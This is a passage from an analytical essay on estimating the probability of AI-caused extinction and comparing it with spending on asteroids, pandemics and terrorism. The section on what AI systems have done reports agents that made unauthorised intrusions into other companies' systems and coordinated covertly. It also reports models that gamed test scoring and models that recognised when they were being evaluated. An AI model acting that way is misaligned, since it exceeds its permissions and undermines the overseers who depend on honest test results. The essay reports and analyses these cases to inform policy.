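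| human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome? | 10% |
| future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years? | 5% |

Losing control of AI is only one way that AI could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but a change of wording was enough to double the estimate.

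The medians also don't show how much the researchers disagreed. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the mean answer to the first question was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because some researchers gave very high figures. A government that found every respondent equally credible should use the mean to calculate its expected loss.

Only the third question has a time limit, and its median answer equals about 0.5% per decade. An answer of 10% would mean about 1% per decade if the risk is spread over a century, or 3.5% per decade if it is spread over 30 years. In Jones's model, a risk of 5% or 10% would therefore justify a large budget only if much of it falls in the next decade or two.

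Forecasts of AI progress are even more sensitive to wording. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automatable only by 2116, although the two achievements are nearly the same. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes in a review of forecasting methods that the 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one from a similar survey the year before.

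Members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they had to answer in odds (such as 1 in 10,000) instead of percentages. Readers pointed out this result in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. An employee of the institute replied that experts and experienced forecasters were probably less affected by the format, but agreed that researchers had hardly studied how people forecast low probabilities.

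Estimates also depend on who is asked. Before a Harvard event on AI risk, attendees gave a median of around 50% when asked a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. AI researchers are a less self-selected group, and AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ* that critics have underestimated the survey's methods. Still, the half of respondents who answered 5% or more make up only about 7% of everyone invited, and the views of those who didn't respond are unknown. AI researchers are also not necessarily experts on AI's dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled machine-learning researchers had had limited exposure to the main ideas of AI safety.

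More than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). This is evidence of concern, but not of how likely they think a catastrophe is, because someone could favour a slowdown whether they put the risk at 1% or 20%.

Some prominent researchers give much higher figures than the survey medians. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%. That is at least 20 times the ten-year equivalent of the survey's 5% per century. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that this is his personal view, not Anthropic's, and that he considers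 the risk from today's models low. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" but added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it".

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) also asked 241 language models the first AI Impacts question. Their answer, 10%, was within the range that people give, but it adds almost no evidence about the risk because the models probably learned from texts that include the same expert surveys.

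### Forecasting tournaments

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term forecasts, mostly about politics and economics. The other 80 were experts, about 30 of them in AI. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win money for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so on distant questions they rewarded participants for predicting the others' answers.

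The institute now also surveys a standing panel of experts. In May and June 2026, it asked the panel about the risk in two scenarios. In the first, progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, while in the second, progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

The table combines the tournament medians given by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute with those in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Catastrophe here means that more than 10% of all people die within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 are left alive. The last two columns convert the forecasts to risks per decade.

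| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Average per decade to 2100 | Per decade, 2031–2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, superforecasters (2022) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 0.05% | 0.015% |
| Extinction, AI experts (2022) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters (2022) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts (2022) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
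| Catastrophe, experts, slow progress (2026) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe, experts, rapid progress (2026) | 1% | 5% | 10% | 1.4% | 2.0% |

The AI experts' 2022 forecasts imply a 4.7% risk of catastrophe between 2031 and 2050, or about 2.4% per decade. This risk is 1 − 0.95 / 0.9965, where 0.95 is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe until 2050 and 0.9965 is the chance of avoiding one until 2030.

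For those two decades, the AI experts put the risk of extinction at about half the 1% in Jones's model, while the superforecasters put it nearly 70 times lower than that 1%. The 2026 panel's answers depend mainly on how fast AI develops. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities and equally likely, its answers would imply a 6% risk of a catastrophe by 2100.

Smaller disasters seem far more likely. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The experts put the chance of such an event coming by 2031, if it happened at all, at one in four. Together, these estimates imply about a 15% chance of one by 2031.

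Another group of experts was much more pessimistic. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be over 85%. The two groups' answers are consistent only if most of these risks would lead to the same few disasters, or if the second group also counted losses that build up gradually. This is a reason to distrust totals made by adding up separate risks.

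### Why discussion didn't close the gap

Four months of argument, with prizes for persuasion, hardly changed participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, particularly on questions about a future so distant that they would never be proved wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and they overestimated how worried others were.

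The format may also have been at fault. Participants who commented on the results described slow written exchanges with large, mostly anonymous teams, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also not a random sample of their fields. About 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

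Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Among the AI experts, the top fifth gave a median extinction risk of 0.24% by 2100, compared with 3% for the whole group. But that top fifth was only five people, and nobody yet knows whether skill at predicting other people's forecasts carries over to predicting events decades away.

Hadshar and the institute's researchers asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000 between existential risks. Despite their disagreement, both gave AI the largest share. When asked to divide $50 billion in a world with no existing spending, superforecasters put nuclear war first and AI second. They could therefore give low estimates of AI risk and still think that it received too little money at the time.

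### How the forecasters did on AI progress

Thirty-eight of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers, and both groups underestimated AI progress. On four tests of AI progress, the experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. One of the four was whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did so in July 2025. The experts had put the probability at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%.

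The experts' better forecasts about AI do not show that they are right about the danger. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, when it actually cost $7.50, and were further off than the superforecasters. Experts may expect too much of whatever technology they study, which happened to help them with AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and simple extrapolation of current trends did at least as well as either. People's accuracy had almost no relation to how much long-term risk they predicted.

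Misjudging the speed of AI progress explains only part of the gap between the groups. In a later survey of participants, superforecasters raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed AGI would arrive by 2070, while AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Most of the disagreement was therefore about what AGI would do once it existed, and progress on mathematics tests provides very little evidence about that.

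### Are these probabilities too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should disregard all such estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that forecasters have no good way to justify their figures to a sceptic.

One way to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe is to use past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, called the reference class. Human extinction caused by AI has no comparable class. Past animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution are little evidence of whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. An analysis of deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction. But titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that such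 an analysis would describe current technology rather than the future systems people fear.

Forecasters could also use a theory. Astronomers can estimate the frequency of enormous asteroid impacts, which nobody has observed, from thousands of small ones and the physics that connects them. Nobody has an equally well-tested theory for AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith instead estimated the chance that several things would all happen by 2070:

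1. Building AI systems that can plan and act strategically becomes feasible and affordable (65%).
2. If so, people have strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
3. If so, it is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. If so, some of these systems do seek power, with effects on the scale of a trillion dollars of damage (65%).

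Multiplying the figures gives about 14%. Setting out the steps shows where people disagree, but the result is no more reliable than the judgements behind it. Lowering every figure by ten percentage points would give 6%, and raising every figure by ten points would give 25%.

A good track record could make up for the lack of past cases or a theory, but it's hard to establish one for rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, one perfect and the other equally good except that they never give a probability below 1%. Telling them apart with a common scoring method would take around 100 million forecasts. The number is so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, and most of the questions are about events that are not rare. A test made up only of rare events would need far fewer questions. If a forecaster gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and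 none happened, the estimates were probably too high, because correct estimates would produce that result only 5% of the time. But doing well on earthquakes or coups would not prove that the same person could forecast extinction.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to be powerful are more likely to study it, and those who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting it.

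### Replies to the objection

Governments already act on judged probabilities when they prepare for a war, a bank failure or a country leaving a currency union, since they have no large set of identical past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works for many political events, but they consider extinction by AI much less similar to anything in the past. This difference is a good reason to give forecasts of AI extinction less weight.

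A government that refuses to estimate the probability of catastrophe still acts as though it had an estimate when it decides whether to fund research. In the earlier example, a $1 billion programme removes one hundredth of the risk of extinction, and the loss of American lives is valued at $3,300 trillion. A government that accepts those figures but rejects the programme is treating the risk as below about 1 in 33,000. It could instead doubt that the research would work, but that is also a judgement about probability.

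As a reader commented below the essay, uncertainty weakens the claims of both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is negligible or, as Narayanan and Kapoor claim, that restrictions on AI would make it worse. They answer that governments must justify burdensome restrictions to the people affected, so the burden of proof should fall on those who want them. This argument is much stronger against a ban on AI models than against a research budget, which costs taxpayers money but stops nobody from building or using AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible, and research into more reliable AI could be one of them.

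Another reader pointed out that a forecast of catastrophe normally accounts for whatever people will do to prevent it, whereas the starting risk in Jones's model is the risk if nobody spends anything. If a forecaster expects safety research to halve a 2% risk, they will forecast 1%. A government that used 1% as the starting risk would undervalue the research, and one that cut its safety research because of the low forecast would help push the risk above 1%.

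In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) thinks expert judgement may be the best evidence available, but that governments should combine it with tools for handling uncertainty that do not require a probability. This seems right, because the forecasts are too crude to distinguish a risk of 0.5% from one of 2%. A government should therefore check whether a programme is worthwhile across the whole range of forecasts, including figures as low as the superforecasters'.

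### What AI systems have done so far

To cause a catastrophe on its own, an AI system would have to be capable of enormous harm, act against the wishes of the people responsible for it, get past their safeguards, obtain the physical means to kill on a vast scale, and overcome attempts to stop it. A catastrophe in which people used AI as a weapon would not require the system to disobey its users. Observations so far are relevant to only some of these steps.

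In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, 700 of them according to the Los Angeles Times, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to solve a problem in a test. METR, which tests what AI systems can do on their own, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research and found that the agents had coordinated without authorisation through a shared message board and kept up the attack for several days. Bloomberg, as relayed by Insider.gr, reported that the OpenAI researchers running the test did not know what was happening and that other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

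These incidents are direct evidence that AI agents can act without permission, cooperate on a large scale and get past a developer's safeguards. They do not show that the agents had lasting goals of their own, would have resisted being switched off or wanted to harm anyone. They also do not show that agents could use access to computers to cause mass deaths.

Many sceptics see the largest gap in the physical steps. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, who thinks an attempt to make a deadly virus would most likely fail because so many things have to go right. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that a much more intelligent AI could trick people into doing the laboratory work, since scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run. Neither claim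 has much direct evidence, because nobody can test a system that does not exist yet.

A randomised trial published in 2026 found that AI systems from mid-2025 did not significantly help novices with biology laboratory work. This makes it less likely that those systems would have enabled an untrained person to make a biological weapon. The trial did not cover newer models, people with scientific training or AI that directs the work itself, and it may have missed a modest effect.

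AI developers also publish danger thresholds, capability levels at which they promise stronger safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the level it calls "Critical" for cybersecurity. In its system card for Mythos 5, published in June, Anthropic said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Thresholds measure what a model could do, not whether it would do it unprompted or whether the safeguards would hold. The companies also set their own thresholds and decide when a model has crossed them, although they have little commercial reason to exaggerate the danger of a product they want to release.

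### Automating AI research

AI could become dangerous much faster if it took over the work of improving AI. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies.

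In 2025, METR concluded that neither GPT-5 nor GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was likely to pose a catastrophic risk by improving itself or copying itself beyond human control. In April 2026, it found that AI agents could do some coding tasks that take a person weeks. In a report of 20 November 2026, it found that models' AI research capabilities were growing rapidly and becoming harder to measure, though the models' judgement still had limitations.

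An AI system's ability to do set tasks does not show that it speeds up research. In METR's randomised trial in early 2025, AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower. In a 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median estimates were that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but METR warned that there were reasons to doubt such large gains. Faster research would not necessarily lead to disaster, because it could also speed up safety work.

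The difficulty of measuring how AI models behave is itself a danger. METR noticed that GPT-5 was increasingly aware of when it was being tested. If a model can recognise a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence that it will behave well elsewhere.

### How much an observation should change the estimate

Bayes' rule gives a way to update a probability when new evidence arrives:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

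The likelihood ratio is how probable the observation would be if a catastrophe were coming, divided by how probable it would be if not. A risk of 0.1% means odds of 1 to 999, and a risk of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. To raise the estimate from 0.1% to 1%, an observation therefore needs a likelihood ratio of

(1/99) / (1/999) = 10.1

The ratio for the Hugging Face incident is probably well below 10. Suppose an incident of this kind had a 90% chance of happening by now if AI were heading for catastrophe. The chance would have to be only about 9% otherwise to give a ratio of 10. But METR had already reported in June 2025 that leading models often cheated on its tests by exploiting faults in the scoring, so a serious case of unauthorised behaviour was fairly likely either way. If the chance was 45% without a coming catastrophe, the ratio is 2, and the incident raises a risk of 0.1% to 0.2%.

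Carlsmith put a 40% probability on the step in his list about unintended power-seeking, so even proof of that step would multiply his overall estimate by only 2.5. A discovery about a single step can raise the overall estimate tenfold only for someone who had given that step a probability of 10% or less. Several incidents can add up to a large change, but those of summer 2026 all involved agents under test at AI companies, so they were too similar to count as independent evidence.

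The biology trial is also weak evidence about the total risk, because it covers only older models and one route to catastrophe. Someone who starts out putting the risk at 0.01% and someone who starts at 10% would still disagree after considering both the incidents and the trial.

### What would be stronger evidence

The Forecasting Research Institute has studied which questions about the near future would tell forecasters most about the long-term danger from AI. Useful findings would be much more likely in a dangerous world than in a safe one, or the reverse. These would be stronger evidence of risk than anything so far:

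- AI agents from several developers pursue a harmful goal that nobody gave them, and return to it after retraining.
- An agent keeps running outside its developer's control for months, pays for its own computing power and defeats serious attempts to shut it down.
- In a large controlled trial with current models, people with little training complete most of the difficult laboratory steps that they fail without AI.
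- AI systems improve their successors with almost no human help, and each generation takes less time than the last.
- Safety methods that work on weaker models repeatedly fail on stronger ones, and developers discover this only after release.

These would be stronger evidence of safety:

- Independent teams plant hidden faults in advanced models, and other researchers who don't know what to look for find nearly all of them, even in models that can recognise ordinary tests.
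- Much more capable agents work for years with access to real systems and cause no serious incidents, under monitoring good enough to have caught the break-ins of 2026.
- Repeated trials with the latest models, large enough to detect a modest effect, find that AI gives neither novices nor trained scientists significant help with the most dangerous laboratory work.
- AI progress slows for several years despite continued investment, which would make the rapid scenario less likely and give safety researchers more time.
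- Defenders with AI tools consistently stop attackers with equally good ones in realistic exercises, including exercises that involve power grids and disease outbreaks.

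## Research and protection against asteroids, pandemics and terrorism

Governments already pay for protection against other rare disasters, but the evidence about how likely and how harmful those disasters are varies widely in quality. Astronomers know the risk from large asteroids well, and four centuries of records give a rough idea of the risk from pandemics. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials spent far more on preventing terrorism than on protection against asteroids or pandemics, with hardly any estimate of the risk from terrorism.

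### Asteroids

One way to estimate how often asteroids hit the Earth is to count craters on the Moon, where no weather wears them away. Laboratories have dated rocks that astronauts brought back from several lunar plains. Scientists divide the number of craters on a plain by its age to get an impact rate, then adjust that rate for the Earth's size and gravity.

The other way is to count the asteroids themselves. No telescope sees them all, but astronomers can estimate how many they have missed from how often they come across ones they already know. If 95 of the next 100 large asteroids they detect are already in the catalogue, it is about 95% complete. (The true figure may be a little lower, since asteroids that are hard to see escape both counts.)

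In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord puts the number of asteroids near the Earth's orbit that are 1 to 10 kilometres wide at about 920, and the chance that one hits us in an average century at 1 in 6,000. Astronomers have found around 95% of them, and none of those is on course to hit the Earth in the next hundred years. Only the missing 5% are still a danger, so the risk for the next century is

1/6,000 × 0.05 = 1/120,000

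The search did not move a single asteroid, but it lowered the estimated risk by a factor of 20.

The astronomers Clark Chapman and David Morrison, who both testified to Congress about impacts, based their argument on expected losses. In a 1994 article, they estimated that an impact big enough to ruin harvests worldwide happens about once in 500,000 years and might kill a quarter of humanity, then about 1.4 billion people. That averages 2,800 deaths a year. In July 1994, while fragments of a comet were crashing into Jupiter, the House science committee asked NASA to plan a catalogue of all near-Earth objects larger than a kilometre. In 1998, NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of the asteroids of that size, which it reached about 13 years later.

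The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner complained in 2005 that NASA was spending only $4 million a year on the search for asteroids. He applied the same arithmetic to tsunamis: if one kills 150,000 people once a century, the average is 1,500 deaths a year, so it is worth spending a moderate amount to prevent many of them, even though most years have no such tsunami.

In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), Jason Matheny considered a $20 billion defence system that would halve a one-in-a-million chance of extinction by asteroid over a century. If humanity would otherwise survive for another 1.6 million years with a population of 10 billion, the system saves 8 billion years of life in expectation, at $2.50 per year. But almost all of those years belong to people not yet born. If only 10 billion living people count, with 40 years left each, it saves 200,000 years of life at $100,000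 per year, about the most that American health economists consider worth paying. The case for the system therefore depends heavily on valuing future generations, unlike the case for a $4 million-a-year asteroid search.

The summary of *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* (2021), a podcast interview, credits this kind of cost-benefit argument with helping NASA to get money for its search for asteroids. If so, the argument worked slowly. Dreier's *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (2019) reports that Congress told NASA in 2005 to find 90% of asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but provided no money to do it. By January 2019 NASA had found only 40% of them, although its planetary defence budget had grown more than fortyfold in ten years.

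Part of the new money paid for DART, a spacecraft that NASA crashed into a 160-metre asteroid in September 2022. The mission cost about $325 million in total. The asteroid orbits a larger one, so astronomers could time its orbit before and after the collision. NASA had set 73 seconds as the minimum change for success, and the orbit became about 33 minutes shorter. Few programmes against catastrophe have had such a clear test, though an asteroid a kilometre wide would be some 250 times heavier.

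Most of the current planetary defence budget goes to NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will look for the remaining asteroids of 140 metres or more. Congress gave it $300 million for 2026, more than the $266.3 million the White House had requested, according to *You just saved NASA's budget* (Kiraly, 2026). A 2026 spending bill with the same sum for the telescope included $341 million for planetary defence as a whole, according to a summary by the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2025). In May 2026, a House committee proposed $283.7 million for the telescope in 2027 (Villafranca, 2026, *FY2027 Appropriations Update*). NASA was still building it in October (NASA, 2026). Spending should drop once the telescope is in space. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) projects $74 million to $84 million a year for planetary defence from 2028.

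Earlier searches have already ruled out most of the danger to civilisation from asteroids, though one of 140 metres could destroy a city or a region. At a House hearing in 2025, Representative George Whitesides still asked whether NASA should spend more "given the catastrophic risk to our country and civilization", The Space Review reported. In 2010 the National Research Council estimated that impacts of all sizes would kill an average of 91 people a year, about a thirtieth of Chapman and Morrison's figure. Much of the fall is due to the searches, and the rest is due to revised estimates of the damage from an impact.

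About four of those 91 deaths would be American, a loss of some $40 million a year at $10 million per life. That is far less than the 2026 budget. The telescope still looks worth buying, because a catalogue of orbits stays useful for decades. Spread over a century, its cost of roughly $1.2 billion comes to $12 million a year. Ignoring discounting and any benefit to other countries, the telescope pays for itself if it helps people prevent about a third of the American loss.

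### Pandemics

Large pandemics are too rare to count over a single lifetime, and medicine has changed too much for old death rates to apply directly. *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) therefore uses two periods. It estimates the mix of small and large epidemics from records since 1600, which include 271 epidemics with known deaths and duration. It estimates how often epidemics arrive from the last 20 years of data, in which seven years had an epidemic. This method works only if the mix of sizes has stayed the same, and the epidemiologists whose method the paper follows found that it had been fairly stable.

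With their parameters, the chance in any year of an epidemic that kills at least i people per thousand per year is roughly

0.133 × (1 + 125 × i)^(−0.71)

They put Covid-19 at 0.32 deaths per thousand people per year, which gives a probability of about 1% a year, or once in 105 years. This probability may be too high, because their table also gives a toll of 21.3 million deaths over three years. That is about 0.9 per thousand per year, for which the formula gives only 0.5%.

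The expected loss hardly depends on where Covid-19 falls on the curve, because it adds up epidemics of every size. On average, the formula implies about 240,000 deaths a year worldwide, nearly all of them in a few terrible years. Glennerster and colleagues value each death at $1.3 million, a global average that is much lower than the American figure because incomes are lower. Adding lost output and missed schooling brings the expected loss to about $430 billion in the first year. Their headline figure is $712 billion a year, the constant sum with the same present value as losses that grow with incomes. (In slides from 2022, *The Value of Pandemic Preparedness*, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan had put it at $800 billion.)

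The estimate is weakest for the most severe pandemics. It caps severity at the highest estimate for the 1918 flu, which is 100 million deaths in a much smaller population. Each year there is a roughly 1 in 1,800 chance that a pandemic reaches that cap, and this chance accounts for about a third of the expected deaths. Halving the cap lowers the annual loss to $494 billion, while removing it raises the loss to $1,486 billion. A discount rate of 2% instead of 4% gives $2,136 billion, and halving the frequency of epidemics gives $356 billion, the lowest result. These results span a sixfold range, which is wide but much narrower than the range of forecasts of extinction from AI.

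Glennerster and colleagues also estimate the value of a programme to produce pandemic vaccines faster. After Covid-19 was discovered, it took about two years to make enough vaccine for 70% of the world's population, and most of that time was spent expanding production after regulators had approved the vaccines. They estimate that spending $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards on factories, supplies and trained staff would cut the time to six months. Compared with waiting until the next pandemic to invest, the programme is worth over $500 billion after costs. That is a good return, but only about 6% of the $8.4 trillion they expect the next serious pandemic to cost.

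Companies won't build this vaccine capacity themselves. Covid-19 vaccines sold for $6 to $40 a dose, while in early 2021 the capacity to make one more course a year was worth about $5,800 to society. Glennerster, Che and colleagues conclude in *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics* that manufacturers often have too little incentive to work quickly or expand.

In September 2021 the White House published a preparedness plan that would have cost about $65 billion over seven to ten years. Besides vaccines, it covered research on treatments and tests, better protective equipment and earlier warning of outbreaks. The administration wanted Congress to provide at least $15 billion as a first instalment in that year's main spending bill, but the bill failed in the Senate and Congress never funded the plan as a whole. In 2023 the government put $5 billion left over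 from the Covid-19 response into better vaccines and treatments. University of Chicago economists have since warned that owners might close factories that can make mRNA vaccines, the type that had proved quickest to develop.

One explanation is that countries leave the cost of extra vaccine capacity to each other, since capacity in one country leaves more vaccine for the rest. But this can't be the main reason in the United States. Glennerster and colleagues calculate that the country would gain $61 billion, or $183 per person, from its own programme even if no other country took part.

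Voters' memories are a better explanation. The *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* summary mentions research showing that spending on flood defences rises after a major flood but soon dwindles. Individuals behave similarly. The economist Justin Gallagher found in 2014 that more Americans buy flood insurance after a local flood, but that the number returns to its earlier level within about nine years.

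Forgetting can't be the full explanation either, because more than 1,500 Americans a day were dying of Covid-19 when the White House published its plan. Congress had already approved trillions of dollars, mainly for relief. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found a similar preference among American voters, who rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that $1 of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. Politicians seeking re-election therefore have little reason to fund preparation, even during a disaster.

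### Terrorism

Terrorism is an exception, because the attacks of 2001 led to lavish spending on prevention. According to *The One Percent Doctrine*, a 2006 book by the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney said in November 2001 that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as though it were certain.

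The doctrine resembles the expected-value argument but leaves out the probability. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (Mueller and Stewart, 2011) puts the damage from a nuclear explosion in Manhattan at up to $5 trillion. A 1% chance of that much damage is an expected loss of $50 billion, which could justify a substantial programme. Treating the explosion as certain raises the expected loss to $5 trillion, which could justify almost any amount of spending.

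Mueller and Stewart searched the Department of Homeland Security's publications extensively and found only one numerical estimate of how much a measure reduced risk. They found no estimate of the likelihood of an attack beyond words such as "high" or "persistent". When the department ranked possible targets, it often gave up to 80 points for vulnerability and consequences and up to 20 for likelihood, then added them. A target that scored 80 for vulnerability and consequences but had no chance of being attacked would therefore rank above one that scored 40 and was certain to be attacked.

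Since nobody had a good estimate of the probability, Mueller and Stewart asked how high it would have to be for the spending to break even. Their calculation goes as follows:

1. By 2009 the United States was spending about $75 billion a year more on homeland security than in 2001. This was made up of $50 billion in federal spending, $15 billion for intelligence and $10 billion from states and cities.
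2. Older security measures and a more watchful public are assumed to prevent half of the damage from terrorism. The new spending is assumed to prevent another 45%.
3. A successful attack is assumed to cost $100 million, a high figure for something like the car bomb that failed to explode in Times Square in 2010.
4. For each attack that would otherwise have succeeded, the new spending is therefore worth 0.45 × $100 million = $45 million.
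5. $75 billion / $45 million = 1,667.

The spending would pay for itself only if there would otherwise have been 1,667 such attacks a year, or more than four a day. The threshold is at least 33 a year for attacks as costly as the London bombings of 2005, about one a year for attacks like those of 11 September, and one every 30 years for a nuclear explosion in New York.

Each of these figures covers only one kind of attack, which makes the spending look slightly worse than it should, since the same measures protect against all of them. Suppose that without the new spending there would be ten $100 million attacks and one London-sized attack every year, another 11 September every 20 years and a nuclear explosion every 100 years. The expected damage is then $1 billion + $5 billion + $10 billion + $50 billion = $66 billion a year. Preventing 45% of it is worth about $30 billion, still only 40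 cents per dollar spent. The spending would break even if the nuclear attack happened about every 33 years. The result therefore depends mostly on the nuclear risk, and Mueller and Stewart reply that anyone worried about that risk should pay for measures aimed at it rather than for general protection.

A defender of the spending could say that attacks are rare because the measures work. Mueller and Stewart answer that the measures would have to be preventing over 3,000 deaths a year in the United States for the risk without them to be one that regulators usually consider unacceptable. They judge that the plots exposed since 2001 would have killed far fewer people, even if all had succeeded. This is persuasive about the exposed plots, but it cannot account for attacks that the extra security deterred people from planning. The 45% is also an assumption, though a generous one.

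The same method can also help with individual measures, whose differences would be hidden in a total for all homeland security. In *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, Stewart and Mueller examined a package that would install a second barrier in front of every cockpit for $13.5 million a year, double a $22 million programme for armed pilots and cut the budget for air marshals by three-quarters, to $300 million. This would lower the total cost from about $1.2 billion a year to $360 million.

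Mueller and Stewart also quote the journalist James Fallows on the politics of security spending. If a politician supports more security and no attack follows, the measures seem to have worked. If an attack does follow, it seems to show that the country needs even more. A politician who opposes the spending can never be proved right and will be blamed for any attack. Pandemic preparation has no similar political advantage, perhaps because voters find it easier to blame a government for failing to stop an enemy than for having too few vaccine factories.

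### How AI compares

| | Source of the probability | Size of the budget | Was the effect measured? | Did early research change the estimate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Craters and telescope surveys | $4 million a year in 2005, about $340 million in 2026 | Yes, by the share of asteroids found and by DART | Yes, the risk from asteroids of 1–10 km fell by a factor of 20 |
| Pandemics | Epidemics since 1600 | $65 billion proposed over 7–10 years, mostly never funded | Partly, from the response to Covid-19 | It narrowed the range, but only to a factor of six |
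| Terrorism | Past attacks, which officials largely ignored | $75 billion a year more than in 2001 | No, the 45% is an assumption | No |

Like an asteroid impact, AI could at worst cause human extinction, and neither has so far killed people on anything like that scale. But when astronomers rule out an impact by a particular asteroid, that finding holds for a century, while a safety test on one AI model provides much weaker evidence about the next model.

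Researchers could estimate the chance of large AI incidents from small ones, as they do for pandemics. There are already enough cases of AI agents breaking into other companies' systems to start a record. However, the method of Glennerster and colleagues works only if the ratio of small events to large ones stays stable, as it apparently has for epidemics since 1600. AI capabilities change within months, so a record from 2026 could be a poor guide to 2030. Research also may not be the main thing missing. In 2021 the world had effective vaccines but too few factories to make enough of them, and companies might similarly know how to make AI safer but fail to do it.

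Unlike asteroids, terrorists can respond to defences by choosing another target. A capable AI system may also respond to the defences against it, since a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. A safety method that prevents 45% of failures in a test may therefore prevent a smaller share in real use.

All three comparisons fail because an AI company that receives a government grant for safety research can also increase the danger. It can use the grant, or the money the grant frees up elsewhere, to build more dangerous systems sooner. NASA cannot increase the number of asteroids, so the worst outcome of funding its search is wasted money. If the company's safety research removes a twentieth of a 1% risk, the risk falls by 0.05 percentage points, but if the programme also adds 0.1 points by speeding up development, the total risk rises.

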